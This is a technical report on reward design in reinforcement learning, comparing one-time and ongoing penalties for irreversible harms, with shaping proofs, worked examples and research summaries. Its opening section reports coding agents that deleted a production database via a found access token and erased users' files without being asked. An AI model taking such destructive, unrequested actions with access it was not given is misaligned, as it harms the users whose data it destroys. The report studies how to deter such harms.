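# One-time versus ongoing penalties for irreversible harms in reward design

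## The two ways to charge for a harm that cannot be undone

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by scoring its actions. The agent might steer a robot or operate a computer. After each action it receives a number, the reward, and training changes its behaviour to increase the total reward. Reward design means choosing these numbers. This is awkward when the agent can't undo a harm, such as deleting the only copy of a file. A designer can respond to such a harm with a one-time penalty, which is a large negative reward on the step where the harm happens. The alternative is an ongoing penalty, a smaller negative reward on that step and on every later step while the harm persists. Courts have long faced a similar choice when awarding damages, between a lump sum and periodic payments.

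An accident in April 2026 gives an idea of these harms. A coding agent at PocketOS, which runs a rental-management platform, deleted the company's live production database, which held its customers' bookings. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) identifies the agent as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, running inside the code editor Cursor. According to Abdelwahab, in the hosting company Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the agent found an access token on the user's machine and used it to send a delete command, which Railway's system carried out immediately, "with no way to undo it". Nobody had told the agent to delete a database; it chose to do so as a step towards fixing an unrelated problem. The backups also disappeared from view. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company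 database in nine seconds* reported that PocketOS fell back on a three-month-old copy and that its founder spent a day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway took two days to recover the data.

Developers already use reward to discourage accidents of this sort. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes training in which a simulated user made conflicting edits while the model worked, and the model earned reward if it didn't revert them. This was a bonus for leaving the edits alone rather than a penalty for destroying them. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that a later model, GPT-5.6, still went beyond the user's intent, rarely but more often than GPT-5.5 did. Willison (2026) reproduces a statement from the same month in which Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI confirmed a handful of cases where GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files. Most commonly,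 the model had tried to redefine the variable that points to the user's home directory and deleted the directory itself by mistake. In eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*, one user says he lost almost everything on his Mac to a command that erases files outright instead of moving them to the Trash.

### Reward, state and return

A state is a full description of the situation at one moment. For an agent that looks after servers, it would cover which machines are up, which disks are nearly full and what data exists. On each step, the agent takes an action, the state changes, and the agent receives a reward. The agent's policy gives the probability of each available action in every state. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

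The return is the sum of the rewards, and the sum usually includes a discount. The discount factor, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

With γ = 0.99, three consecutive rewards of 1 add up to 1 + 0.99 + 0.9801 = 2.9701. Discounting makes little difference over three steps, but a reward 69 steps away counts for about half its undiscounted value, and one 500 steps away counts for less than 1%. Discounting also lets an endless stream of rewards add up to a finite number. A stream of future penalties therefore has a present value, the single amount that it is worth now.

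Training often proceeds in episodes, each a single run of the task, after which the environment is reset to a starting state. With robots, this reset typically happens every few hundred steps, according to *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022), and it can take a lot of human labour.

An agent can reach a point of no return in this framework by entering either a terminal state or an absorbing state, and the two terms are easy to confuse. A terminal state ends the episode, so no further reward arrives. An agent never leaves an absorbing state, but the steps continue and rewards may continue too. A designer could model a robot lying on its back either way. If the absorbing state gives zero reward, the return is the same as if the episode had ended. If it gives −1 per step, the return is very different. An ongoing penalty can be applied only if there are later steps.

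### What makes a harm irreversible

In this report, an irreversible harm is a change to the world that no later action by the agent can undo.

Xie and colleagues define irreversibility formally. A state is reversible if the agent can reach it from the start and get back, where each trip requires only that some sequence of actions has a chance of succeeding. A state with no way back is irreversible. Every state after an irreversible one is therefore also irreversible, so a run can go from reversible to irreversible at most once. A harm flag records that moment with a state variable that is 0 before the harm and 1 after it.

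Both penalties require knowing when the harm happened. Because the flag changes only once, Xie and colleagues can find the change by binary search. A person looks at the middle of the run, judges whether things were still recoverable, and repeats this on the half that must contain the change. A run of 1,000 steps needs about ten such judgements instead of a thousand.

The words "of the agent" matter because other people may be able to repair what the agent can't. The agent at PocketOS had no command that would restore the database, and the loss looked permanent for two days, but Railway's staff were able to restore it. Rahaman, Wolf and colleagues (2019), in *Learning the Arrow of Time*, raise the same difficulty with a smashed vase. Most people can't repair one, but someone who practises kintsugi, the Japanese craft of mending broken pottery, can. Their method estimates irreversibility from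 observed behaviour, so the answer depends on whose behaviour it observes. They use an agent that acts at random, because random actions are very unlikely to mend a vase. This is a sensible convention, but it would class many things that a skilled agent could fix as irreversible.

Many irreversible changes are harmless, and some are the point of the task. Rahaman and colleagues mention the Atari game Breakout, where players score by clearing bricks that don't come back. Analysis of which states connect to which can't show that losing an archive is harmful and clearing a brick is not, so the designer has to make that judgement.

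### When the agent stops and when it carries on

Research on safe exploration studies how to keep agents out of states that "prematurely and irreversibly terminate the agent and/or damage the environment" (Rahaman et al.). Terminating the agent and damaging the environment affect reward quite differently.

Suppose first that the harm stops the agent. A walking robot might fall over and be unable to get up. In the main example of Xie and colleagues, a robot arm pushes an object off the table and can no longer reach it. The arm can still move, but it can't make progress until a person puts the object back. Even if the designer adds no penalty, the agent loses whatever reward it would have earned. If it could have earned 1 on every future step, the discounted value of that loss is 100 at γ = 0.99.

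Xie and colleagues add an explicit, ongoing penalty on top of that loss. As soon as the agent enters an irreversible state, they replace its ordinary reward on every step with the constant R_min − ε, where R_min is the worst ordinary reward and ε is a margin the designer picks. The discounted total of these penalties is (R_min − ε)/(1 − γ). If ordinary rewards run from 0 to 1 and the margin is 1, the agent gets −1 per step, and at γ = 0.99 the discounted total is −100.

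An irreversible harm can also fall on the world and leave the agent able to keep working. In the standard illustration, which Rahaman and colleagues take from earlier work on AI safety, a cleaning robot has to move a box across a room and knocks over a vase because the quickest path runs through it. The robot is undamaged and delivers the box, so its reward is as high as if it had avoided the vase, or higher because it saved time. The return doesn't reflect the broken vase unless the designer adds a penalty, so deterring the robot depends entirely on the size and timing of that penalty.

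Rahaman and colleagues penalize the robot only once for breaking the vase. Their method learns a score for each state that tends to rise as irreversible things happen, so a room with more broken vases scores higher. On each step, they subtract from the reward an amount proportional to any rise in the score. The robot therefore receives a penalty on the step when the vase breaks, but not on later steps when it does only reversible things, because those leave the score unchanged.

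Xie and colleagues' rule would not suit the cleaning robot. It replaces the reward with a constant, which does little damage when the agent is stuck and has nothing useful left to do. But a robot that has broken a vase still has boxes to move, and under that rule it would receive the same reward whether it moved them or not. When the agent can continue working, an ongoing penalty should be subtracted from the task reward, so that the agent is still rewarded for useful work.

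### The archive example

The second situation, in which the agent carries on, is harder for a designer. Suppose an agent maintains a group of servers and earns 1 on each step when everything runs properly and less when something is wrong. A disk fills up, and the reward drops to 0.5. The agent can clear space carefully, or it can save a couple of steps by deleting a large unlabelled volume. The volume may be junk, or it may hold the only copy of an archive. If it holds the archive, deleting it destroys the archive for good, but the servers run perfectly and the agent goes back to earning 1 per step.

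The discount factor is γ = 0.99. The designer is considering a one-time penalty of C = 100 or an ongoing penalty of c = 1 per step. Here are the rewards for a six-step run in which the disk fills up on step 2 and the agent takes the shortcut on step 3, destroying the archive.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Harm flag after the step | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
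| Reward with the one-time penalty | 1 | 0.5 | −99 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reward with the ongoing cost | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without any penalty, the discounted return over the six steps is 5.36. The one-time penalty of 100 applies at step 3, where discounting reduces it to 98.01, and it lowers the return to −92.65. The ongoing penalty has applied only four times by step 6, totaling 3.86 after discounting, which leaves a return of about 1.50.

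Although these totals differ widely, the two schemes are exactly equivalent if the run never ends and the archive never comes back. The charges of 1 per step then continue forever, and their discounted sum is also 98.01, so a policy that maximises the return would behave identically under either scheme.

The agent's behaviour changes if the run really does stop after step 6. Clearing the disk carefully would have earned it 0.5 instead of 1 on steps 3 and 4, so the shortcut gains it about 0.98 after discounting. With a charge of 98.01, the shortcut is worthwhile only if the chance of destroying the archive is below about 1%, but with a charge of 3.86 it is worthwhile at any chance up to about 25%. The loss of the archive is the same in both cases, and the charges differ only because of the number of steps left on which to apply them.

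The two schemes handle repair differently, as they do deadlines. If the PocketOS agent had been under an ongoing penalty, the charges could have stopped when Railway recovered the data, whereas a one-time penalty would have stood unless the designer reversed part of it. Losing a week of the archive is also not as bad as losing all of it, so a designer who has set the penalty for total loss at 100 still needs figures for smaller losses. Courts face a similar problem when they set damages for injury relative to death. Even when the two schemes give equal returns, the agent has to learn from the rewards as they arrive. The one-time penalty produces a single −99 among ordinary rewards, while the ongoing penalty produces a long run of zeros where there would have been ones. One of these patterns may be much easier for a learning algorithm to trace back to the deleted volume than the other.

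## Converting an ongoing cost into a one-time penalty

In the archive example, a penalty of 1 on every step had the same discounted total as a single penalty of 100, as long as the run never ended. The same conversion works for any constant per-step penalty c and any discount factor below 1.

Under the ongoing scheme, the designer subtracts c from the reward on every step that ends with the harm flag at 1. Counted from the harmful step, the present value of those charges is

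S = c + γc + γ²c + γ³c + …

Everything after the first term is γ times the whole series, so S = c + γS, which gives S = c/(1−γ). With c = 1 and γ = 0.99, S = 1/0.01 = 100.

The designer could simply drop the ongoing charges and subtract S on the harmful step. This is nearly right, but it leaves open what should happen if the agent later undoes the harm. A technique called potential-based shaping covers that case too. The designer first gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. Here the potential is the whole future bill for the harm:

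Φ(s) = −h(s) · c/(1−γ)

where h(s) is the harm flag. The potential is therefore 0 before the harm and −c/(1−γ) after it. On each step from a state s to a state s′, the designer adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward. Only four things can happen to the flag on a step:

| Step | Flag before → after | Ongoing cost | Added term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens | 0 → 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful step | 0 → 1 | −c | −γc/(1−γ) | −c/(1−γ) |
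| Later step | 1 → 1 | −c | +c | 0 |
| Repair | 1 → 0 | 0 | +c/(1−γ) | +c/(1−γ) |

On the harmful step, the added term is γ times the new potential, or −γc/(1−γ). Together with the usual per-step penalty, this gives −c − γc/(1−γ) = −c/(1−γ). On a later step the potential doesn't change, so the added term is −γc/(1−γ) + c/(1−γ) = c, which cancels the per-step penalty. On a repair step there is no per-step penalty, and subtracting the old potential gives the agent c/(1−γ), returning the full one-time penalty.

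With the archive numbers, the penalty is 1 + 99 = 100 at the harmful step and 1 − 1 = 0 at each later step, and the refund is 100. Suppose the agent restores the archive ten steps after destroying it. Under the ongoing cost, it receives ten penalties of 1, which total 9.56 when discounted to the time of the harm. Under the one-time penalty, it loses 100 and gets 100 back ten steps later. That refund is worth 90.44 at the time of the harm, so the net penalty is also 9.56.

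In code, the conversion is a small function that takes a reward from which the ongoing cost has already come off:

```python
def convert(reward, h, h_next, c, gamma):
    bill = c / (1 - gamma)
    return reward - gamma * h_next * bill + h * bill
```

It's easy to be off by one here. If the designer instead penalizes every step that *starts* with the flag at 1, the harmful step itself isn't penalized and the penalties begin one step later. The equivalent one-time penalty is then γc/(1−γ), or 99 for the archive. The refund is also 99, because the repair step starts with the flag at 1 and is still penalized. A difference of 1% will rarely matter, but at γ = 0.9 the two conventions give 10 and 9.

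### Why the agent's behaviour stays the same

Adding rewards can change an agent's behaviour in ways its designer never wanted. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, cites a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for driving a bicycle towards a goal but didn't punish it for driving away. The agent drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

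In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out which added rewards leave the optimal policies unchanged. (Porteus had established a similar result in 1975, according to the course notes *Reward Shaping*.) Under their theorem, as restated in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026), adding a term of the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) preserves the optimal policies in any environment, and no other kind of added term does so in every environment and for every task reward.

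Sufficiency has a short proof. Over a run through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the added terms contribute this to the return:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) in the second, the γ²Φ(s₂) in the second cancels the −γ²Φ(s₂) in the third, and so on. After T steps, only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. If the potential is bounded and the run never ends, γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero as T grows. The remaining term, −Φ(s₀), depends only on the starting state, which the agent doesn't choose. Every policy's return therefore changes by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same.

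In the six-step run from the archive example, the return was 1.50 under the ongoing cost and −92.65 under the one-time penalty. The archive was intact at the start, so Φ(s₀) = 0, and the leftover term after six steps is 0.99⁶ × (−100) = −94.15, which is the difference between the two returns. This term represents the cost of all the steps after the sixth, which the one-time penalty already includes and the ongoing cost does not. After 500 steps, the leftover term is below 0.7 in magnitude.

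An agent that has destroyed the archive has the same reason to look after the servers under either scheme. If we start counting from a state in which the archive is already gone, −Φ(s₀) is +100, so every policy has a future return 100 higher under the one-time penalty than under the ongoing cost. Klassen derives the same result for single actions, showing that shaping changes the value of taking action a in state s by −Φ(s), which doesn't depend on a. Adding 100 to the value of every action doesn't change which is best. This is also clear without the algebra when nothing can switch the flag back, because the agent incurs the charge of 1 whatever it does.

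These equalities hold for every policy, including bad ones. A policy that falls 2 short of the optimum under one scheme also falls 2 short under the other, which is useful because training rarely finds the exact optimum. The agent may still learn faster under one scheme than the other. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that shaping affects a learner much like changing its starting estimates does.

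### What necessity does and doesn't mean

No potential can turn the ongoing cost into a one-time penalty of 100 with no refund. The penalty on the harmful step requires a potential of −100 after the harm, and that potential requires a refund of 100 on repair. By the necessity half of the theorem, leaving out the refund must change the optimal policy in some environment. For example, if the agent can restore the archive by giving up 20 in task reward, it should do so under the ongoing cost, because that avoids charges worth about 100. Under the penalty with no refund, it should leave the archive unrestored, because it would give up 20 and gain nothing.

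The necessity result concerns all environments taken together, but a designer usually has one in mind. Suppose that deleting the unlabelled volume destroys the archive one time in ten. The agent does best to clear the disk carefully whether the penalty is 100 or 200, even though the change from 100 to 200 isn't shaping. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, prove that every non-trivial environment allows added rewards that preserve the optimal policies without having the potential-based form that earlier methods used. So if two penalties don't differ by shaping, they could lead to different behaviour in some environment, but the designer still has to check whether they do in the one at hand.

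The original proof of necessity also assumed that any state might follow any other, even an intact archive following a destroyed one. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) weakens this assumption by letting the designer rule out some transitions in advance. It proves that potential-based shaping is still the only safe addition, provided that wherever two different states could come next, different actions can lead to them. In this framework impossible transitions get no reward, so if the archive really can't come back, the penalties with and without a refund are the same reward function.

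### The conversion inside a learning algorithm

Xie and colleagues built the conversion to a one-time penalty into PAINT (proactive agent interventions), the algorithm that applies their ongoing penalty of R_min − ε per step. PAINT therefore doesn't have to add up those penalties through experience.

PAINT modifies value-based algorithms, which keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s and continuing from there. Such an algorithm normally moves each estimate towards a target made of the reward just received plus γ times the estimate for the next state and action. PAINT has two cases:

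- If s′ is reversible, the target is r + γQ(s′, a′).
- If s′ is irreversible, the target is (R_min − ε)/(1−γ).

The second target is the discounted total of the penalties, −100 in the earlier example (rewards from 0 to 1, ε = 1, γ = 0.99). The learner gets this total at once instead of having to learn the value of an endless series of −1s over many updates. The total is exact because the reward in an irreversible state is constant. The archive agent still receives task reward after the harm, so only its penalties can be summed in advance. Its target on the harmful step would be the task reward, minus 100, plus γ times the value of the task rewards still to come, which is the same target the one-time penalty gives.

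Xie and colleagues prove that when outcomes are deterministic, any action that leads to a reversible state has a higher value than any action that leads to an irreversible one, for every policy and every positive ε. The worst a reversible action can do is earn R_min and be followed immediately by an irreversible step. With the numbers above, its value is then 0 + 0.99 × (−100) = −99, which is still higher than −100. When outcomes are random, the guarantee holds only if the safer action's chance of staying reversible is more than 1/(1−γ) times the dangerous action's chance. At γ = 0.99 that is more than a hundred times, so the guarantee doesn't apply to an action that destroys an archive one time in ten.

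The algorithm also needs a way to identify irreversible states. PAINT trains a classifier on labels a person supplies through binary search, and the agent asks for a reset when the classifier gives the current state less than a one-half chance of being reversible. Xie and colleagues bound the damage from classifier errors, but the bound is loose. With the numbers above, if the classifier is off by at most 0.01 in every state, the bound allows a loss of 400, while possible returns span a range of only 200, so the case for PAINT depends on its experiments.

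Xie and colleagues tested PAINT on four simulated tasks. In a maze, the agent could fall into trenches that it couldn't leave. In two others, a robot arm moved a mug or inserted a peg and could drop the object out of reach. In the last, a running robot could flip onto its back. PAINT used about 3,260 labels in the maze to cover 200,000 visited states. The mug and peg tasks took 80 and 124 resets, and Xie and colleagues report up to 15 times fewer interventions than earlier methods on tasks of this kind. The running robot took about 750 resets, roughly as many as a competing method that received a label on every step.

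These savings are in human effort, and we can learn little from them about the conversion itself. In the maze, one competing method, SMBPO, used the same rule for irreversible states and differed mainly in needing a label for every step. The maze classifier also marked many reversible areas as irreversible. This did no harm because those areas weren't on the way to the goal, but a designer who penalises an agent for real damage can't count on false alarms being harmless.

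### Checking that two penalties are equivalent

Jenner and colleagues give a test that a designer can do by hand. If two reward functions differ only by shaping, the difference between them must have the same discounted total along any two two-step routes that start in the same state and end in the same state. In the archive example, one route destroys the archive and then waits, and the other waits and then destroys it. Switching from an ongoing cost of 1 to a one-time penalty of 100 changes the reward by −99 on the harmful step and by +1 on each later step. With a discount factor of 0.99, the first route totals −99 + 0.99 × 1 = −98.01, and the second totals 0.99 × (−99) = −98.01. With a one-time penalty of 50, the totals would be −48.01 and −48.51, so that penalty isn't equivalent to the ongoing cost.

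Researchers have also developed general measures of the distance between reward functions. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced one called EPIC. It first rewrites each reward function R in a canonical form, which comes out identical for any two functions that differ only by shaping:

canonical reward = R(s, a, s′) + γm(s′) − m(s) − γM

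Here m(s) is the average reward for moving from s to a randomly drawn state, and M is the average of m over all states. The table shows the result for the archive at γ = 0.99, with the task reward left out and the flag drawn as 0 or 1 with equal probability.

| Flag before → after | Ongoing cost | Canonical | One-time, with refund | Canonical | One-time, no refund | Canonical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
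| 0 → 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 25.25 |
| 0 → 1 | −1 | −0.5 | −100 | −0.5 | −100 | −25.25 |
| 1 → 1 | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 24.75 |
| 1 → 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 100 | 0.5 | 0 | −24.75 |

For example, the canonical reward for the harmful step with a refund is −100 + 0.99 × 50 + 50 = −0.5, because the average reward is −50 from an intact archive, +50 from a destroyed one and 0 overall. The ongoing cost gives the same figure, and the two schemes also agree on the other rows.

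EPIC then turns the correlation ρ between the canonical rewards into a distance, √((1−ρ)/2). The distance between the ongoing cost and the one-time penalty is 0 with the refund and about 0.70 without it, close to the 0.71 between two completely uncorrelated reward functions. EPIC gives this large distance even if the archive can never come back and the two schemes produce identical behaviour, because it includes the repair step whether or not repair is possible. Gleave and colleagues did this deliberately, because a transition that is impossible in training may become possible when the agent is in use. If the archive might have a hidden backup, the distance of 0.70 is a fair warning that the two schemes could produce different behaviour.

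*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) defines a family of distances between reward functions in one particular environment. A STARC distance is 0 exactly when two reward functions rank all policies in the same order. To get a canonical form, the designer can pick any policy, compute the value V(s) of each state under it, and replace each reward by the average of R − V(s) + γV(s′) over the possible next states. If the chosen policy never destroys the archive, then under the ongoing cost an intact archive has value 0 and a destroyed one has value −100. An action that is certain to destroy the archive gets −1 − 0 − 99 = −100, and each later step gets −1 + 100 − 99 = 0, which are the rewards of the one-time penalty. The values V(s) equal the potential Φ(s) in the original conversion, so computing this canonical form is the same as doing that conversion. When repair is impossible, including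 a refund doesn't change the result, because the canonical form uses only possible transitions.

STARC also ignores changes that leave an action's expected reward the same. If each deletion has a 10% chance of destroying the archive, a penalty of 10 for every deletion ranks policies in the same order as a penalty of 100 for each deletion that destroys it.

Neither measure depends on the scale of a reward function, so if a designer compares the harm penalties alone, a penalty of 50 looks equivalent to a penalty of 100. The comparison has to include the task reward or use the canonical rewards before any rescaling. Estimates from samples can also be inaccurate. When Skalse and colleagues compared a reward function for a simulated robot arm with a shaped version of itself, the true distance was 0, but their estimate was about 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 2, probably because the noise could only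 add to the total. For a single harm flag, working through the four possible steps by hand is quicker and more reliable.

### Conditions for the conversion

The two schemes are equivalent under four conditions.

1. The run never ends, or the designer handles its end correctly. Otherwise the leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T) remains, and it can be nearly as large as the penalty itself. The standard remedy is to fix the potential at 0 in terminal states. With no discounting at all, γ = 1 and the formula c/(1−γ) has no finite value.

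2. The cost and the discount factor stay fixed, and training uses the same γ as the formula. If someone converts a cost of 1 at γ = 0.99 and then trains at 0.999, the ongoing cost is worth 1,000 but the penalty is still 100. A potential that changes over time can also work if each step uses the old potential for s and the new one for s′, as Bahrpeyma explains. Learning a potential during training is riskier. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, found that a published method for doing so could change the optimal policy, although its developers had claimed otherwise.

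3. The state includes the harm flag. Without it, neither the reward function nor the agent can distinguish the step that destroys the archive from a later step on which it is already gone. The designer might then charge the agent a second time for deleting an empty volume.

4. If anything the agent does could reverse the harm, the one-time penalty comes with a refund of c/(1−γ). If nothing could, the designer can leave the refund out.

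## Setting the size of the penalty under discounting

An agent that maximises its return will accept a finite penalty whenever the gain is large enough. Suppose a shortcut adds 5 in task reward but may destroy the archive, which carries a one-time penalty C. The expected penalty is C times the probability of destruction, so the agent takes the shortcut whenever that probability is below 5/C. At C = 100, the threshold is 5%. To lower it to 1 in 1,000, the designer has to raise C to 5,000.

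The agent applies this threshold to each shortcut separately. If it meets a hundred of them, each with a 1% chance of destroying the archive, it does best to take them all, and by the end there is a 63% chance that the archive is gone.

### Making a fatal action unprofitable

No finite penalty deters every small risk, but a large enough one can deter actions that are certain to end in harm. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) worked out how large a penalty is enough. Their algorithm, SMBPO, was one of the methods compared with PAINT in the maze.

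An action can be fatal well before anything bad happens. A car that is going too fast to stop may still be some way from the pedestrian. Let H* be the longest possible delay, in steps, between the fatal action and the disaster. In SMBPO the disaster is an absorbing state, where the agent earns nothing more and pays c on every step. The best that a fatal action can achieve is the highest reward, r_max, for H* steps, followed by −c forever:

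[r_max(1 − γ^H*) − cγ^H*]/(1−γ)

After a safe action, the agent can stay safe forever, and the worst it can then earn is the lowest reward, r_min, on every step. That is worth r_min/(1−γ). The fatal action is always the worse choice if the first amount is below the second, which rearranges to:

c > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H* − r_max

The formula changes if the agent keeps receiving reward after the harm, like the agent that looks after the servers. Its best result after a fatal action is r_max on every step forever, minus the penalties, so the same comparison gives c > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H*, without the final −r_max of the earlier formula. The table shows both bounds for rewards between 0 and 1 at γ = 0.99, with the equivalent one-time penalty in brackets.

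| Longest delay before the harm | Harm ends all earning | Agent keeps earning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 steps | 0 (0) | 1 (100) |
| 10 steps | 0.11 (11) | 1.11 (111) |
| 100 steps | 1.73 (173) | 2.73 (273) |
| 500 steps | 151 (15,100) | 152 (15,200) |

With a short delay, the first bound is low because the disaster already ends the agent's future reward, so the penalty only has to outweigh what the agent can collect before the disaster. A designer who took the figure of 11 from a robot that falls over and used it for an agent that destroys archives would set the penalty ten times too low. With a delay of 500 steps, the two bounds are nearly equal because discounting shrinks the penalty to less than 1% of its size, and almost all of each bound goes toward offsetting that.

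Both are worst-case bounds because they must hold for any task with rewards in that range. A designer who knows the gain g from the harmful action, the chance p that it causes harm and the delay H needs only a penalty C > g/(pγ^H). In the archive example, clearing carefully reduces the agent's reward by about 1, so a penalty just above 1 would deter a deletion that is certain to destroy the archive immediately. If the chance of destroying it is only one in ten, the penalty has to be above 10.

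Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, prove a more general result for one-time penalties. If harm follows a fatal action within a bounded time, any penalty above a finite threshold makes the best safe policy the best policy overall. The threshold grows exponentially with the ratio of this delay to how far ahead the agent looks. They therefore advise penalising the earlier of two events when it makes the later one inevitable.

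The threshold also depends on the rest of the reward. Massiani and colleagues simulated a satellite that could crash or drift out of radio range. When it earned reward only for settling at the right point, a penalty of 1 was enough. When it earned reward for being at roughly the right distance, whatever its speed, the penalty had to be 111, because the satellite could collect reward while heading for a crash.

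SMBPO uses the first formula. It learns a model of the environment, simulates ten steps ahead from states the agent has visited, and sets c from the highest and lowest rewards seen so far. Thomas and colleagues tested it on four simulated robots that earned reward for moving forward. Three of them could fall over, and the fourth could hit its head on the ground. Averaged over five runs, SMBPO matched or beat four other safe-learning methods on reward and had far fewer accidents. When the researchers fixed c by hand, larger values led to fewer accidents and slower learning. Every accident ended the episode, so we can learn little from these results about an agent that keeps earning reward after an accident.

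The proof also requires deterministic outcomes, though an appendix sketches an extension to random ones. It counts an action as safe if the agent can then keep the chance of disaster below p, and it assumes that every other action leads to disaster within H steps with probability at least q. The formula gives a usable penalty only if qγ^H is greater than p, but the appendix also states that q can't exceed p. This is true whenever some action falls exactly on the threshold, so the extension works only where a clear gap separates safe actions from dangerous ones. If p is 1%, q is 50% and H is 10, the required penalty is about 1.24 per step, more than ten times the figure for deterministic outcomes.

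Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) give a formula in *ROSARL* for setting the penalty when outcomes are random. It assumes no discounting and covers only harms that end the run. The penalty is (r_max − r_min) × D/K, where D is the longest expected time to the end of a run under any policy, and K is the smallest difference that the choice of policy can make to the chance of ending safely. With rewards from 0 to 1, D = 50 and K = 0.1, the penalty is 500. In practice, their algorithm estimates the penalty from the agent's predictions of return. They tested it in a small grid containing lava, where a random move replaced the agent's choice a quarter of the time. Penalties that were too small led the agent into the lava, and very large ones slowed its learning.

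### Changing the discount factor

A designer may get the size of the penalty right and then change γ for an unrelated reason. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) observe that nearly all the papers they reviewed discounted future reward to help the learning algorithm, even though the tasks called for no discounting. Changing γ changes the total size of an ongoing penalty but not the size of a one-time penalty. After discounting, a penalty of 1 per step adds up to 10 at γ = 0.9, 100 at 0.99 and 1,000 at 0.999.

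The agent compares the penalty with a gain, and γ may change the value of that gain too, so the one-time penalty is not necessarily the better choice. The next table gives the highest chance of harm the agent will accept for a single gain of 5 and for a lasting gain of 0.05 per step.

| γ | Single gain, ongoing cost of 1 | Single gain, one-time penalty of 100 | Lasting gain, ongoing cost of 1 | Lasting gain, one-time penalty of 100 |
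|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50% | 5% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 0.99 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 0.999 | 0.5% | 5% | 5% | 50% |

If an agent deletes a volume to save a few steps, it gains only once, so a one-time penalty keeps its attitude to risk stable as γ changes. If the deletion instead makes the servers slightly faster forever, an ongoing cost keeps that attitude stable, because the gain and the cost grow together as γ rises. A one-time penalty is dangerous in this second case when γ is high, because the agent will accept an even chance of destroying the archive for an improvement of 0.05 per step.

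The single-gain columns assume the harm is immediate. If it occurs 100 steps after the action, a one-time penalty of 100 is worth 90 at the moment of choice when γ = 0.999, 37 when γ = 0.99, and almost nothing when γ = 0.9.

### Valuing the harm more patiently than the task

A discount factor that suits the servers may not suit the archive. An agent that handles a stream of small faults may not need to look more than a few hundred steps ahead, but people may want the archive for decades. The obvious remedy is to discount the task reward at 0.99 and the harm penalty at 0.999, then add the two totals.

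An agent with this objective doesn't keep to its own plans. Suppose a shortcut gains 5 and carries an expected penalty of 4. Taking it now is worth 5 − 4 = 1, so the agent takes it. The same shortcut 100 steps from now has a present value of 5 × 0.366 − 4 × 0.905 = −1.79, so the agent plans to refuse it. But when the hundredth step comes, the shortcut is again worth 1, and the agent takes it.

Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, gives an example in which the agent ends up with the worst available outcome. On each step it can play, for a reward of 0.5 discounted at 0.5, or work, for a reward of 0.3 discounted at 0.9. Working forever is worth 3.00 and playing forever is worth 1.00. The best plan is to play once and then work forever, which is worth 3.20. But the agent faces the same choice on every step, so it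 keeps playing forever.

Pitis also proves that if the objectives have different discount factors, no choice of weights lets a reward based on the ordinary state meet three requirements that seem reasonable: the agent's preferences under uncertainty are coherent, it sticks to its plans, and it is indifferent between two options whenever they are equally good by each objective. To meet all three, the agent has to keep some memory of the past, though one extra number per objective is enough. In the archive example, the weight on the harm relative to the task would grow by a factor of 0.999/0.99 on every step, doubling about every 77 steps, so the agent would become steadily more cautious, as it planned to. Pitis points out that this lets the preferences at the first step control all later steps, and suggests letting the old weights fade.

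A one-time penalty is a simpler solution. The designer values the loss using the patient discount factor, which gives 1/(1 − 0.999) = 1,000, applies a penalty of that size when the harm happens, and trains with γ = 0.99 throughout. Only one discount factor governs the agent's choices, so it keeps to its plans. However, the agent still discounts future harm at the impatient rate, so it counts a loss 100 steps away as 366, while the patient valuation would give 905. An ongoing penalty of 10 per step has the same effect as this one-time penalty.

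Some safe-learning algorithms use a separate discount factor for safety, but it is often lower than the one for reward. When Thomas and colleagues tuned the methods they compared with SMBPO, they tried safety discount factors from 0.5 to 0.7. At 0.6, an accident ten steps away counts for 0.6% of an immediate one. Such a low factor may make the estimates easier to learn, but it understates how much the accident matters.

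### Delay, and harm that would have happened anyway

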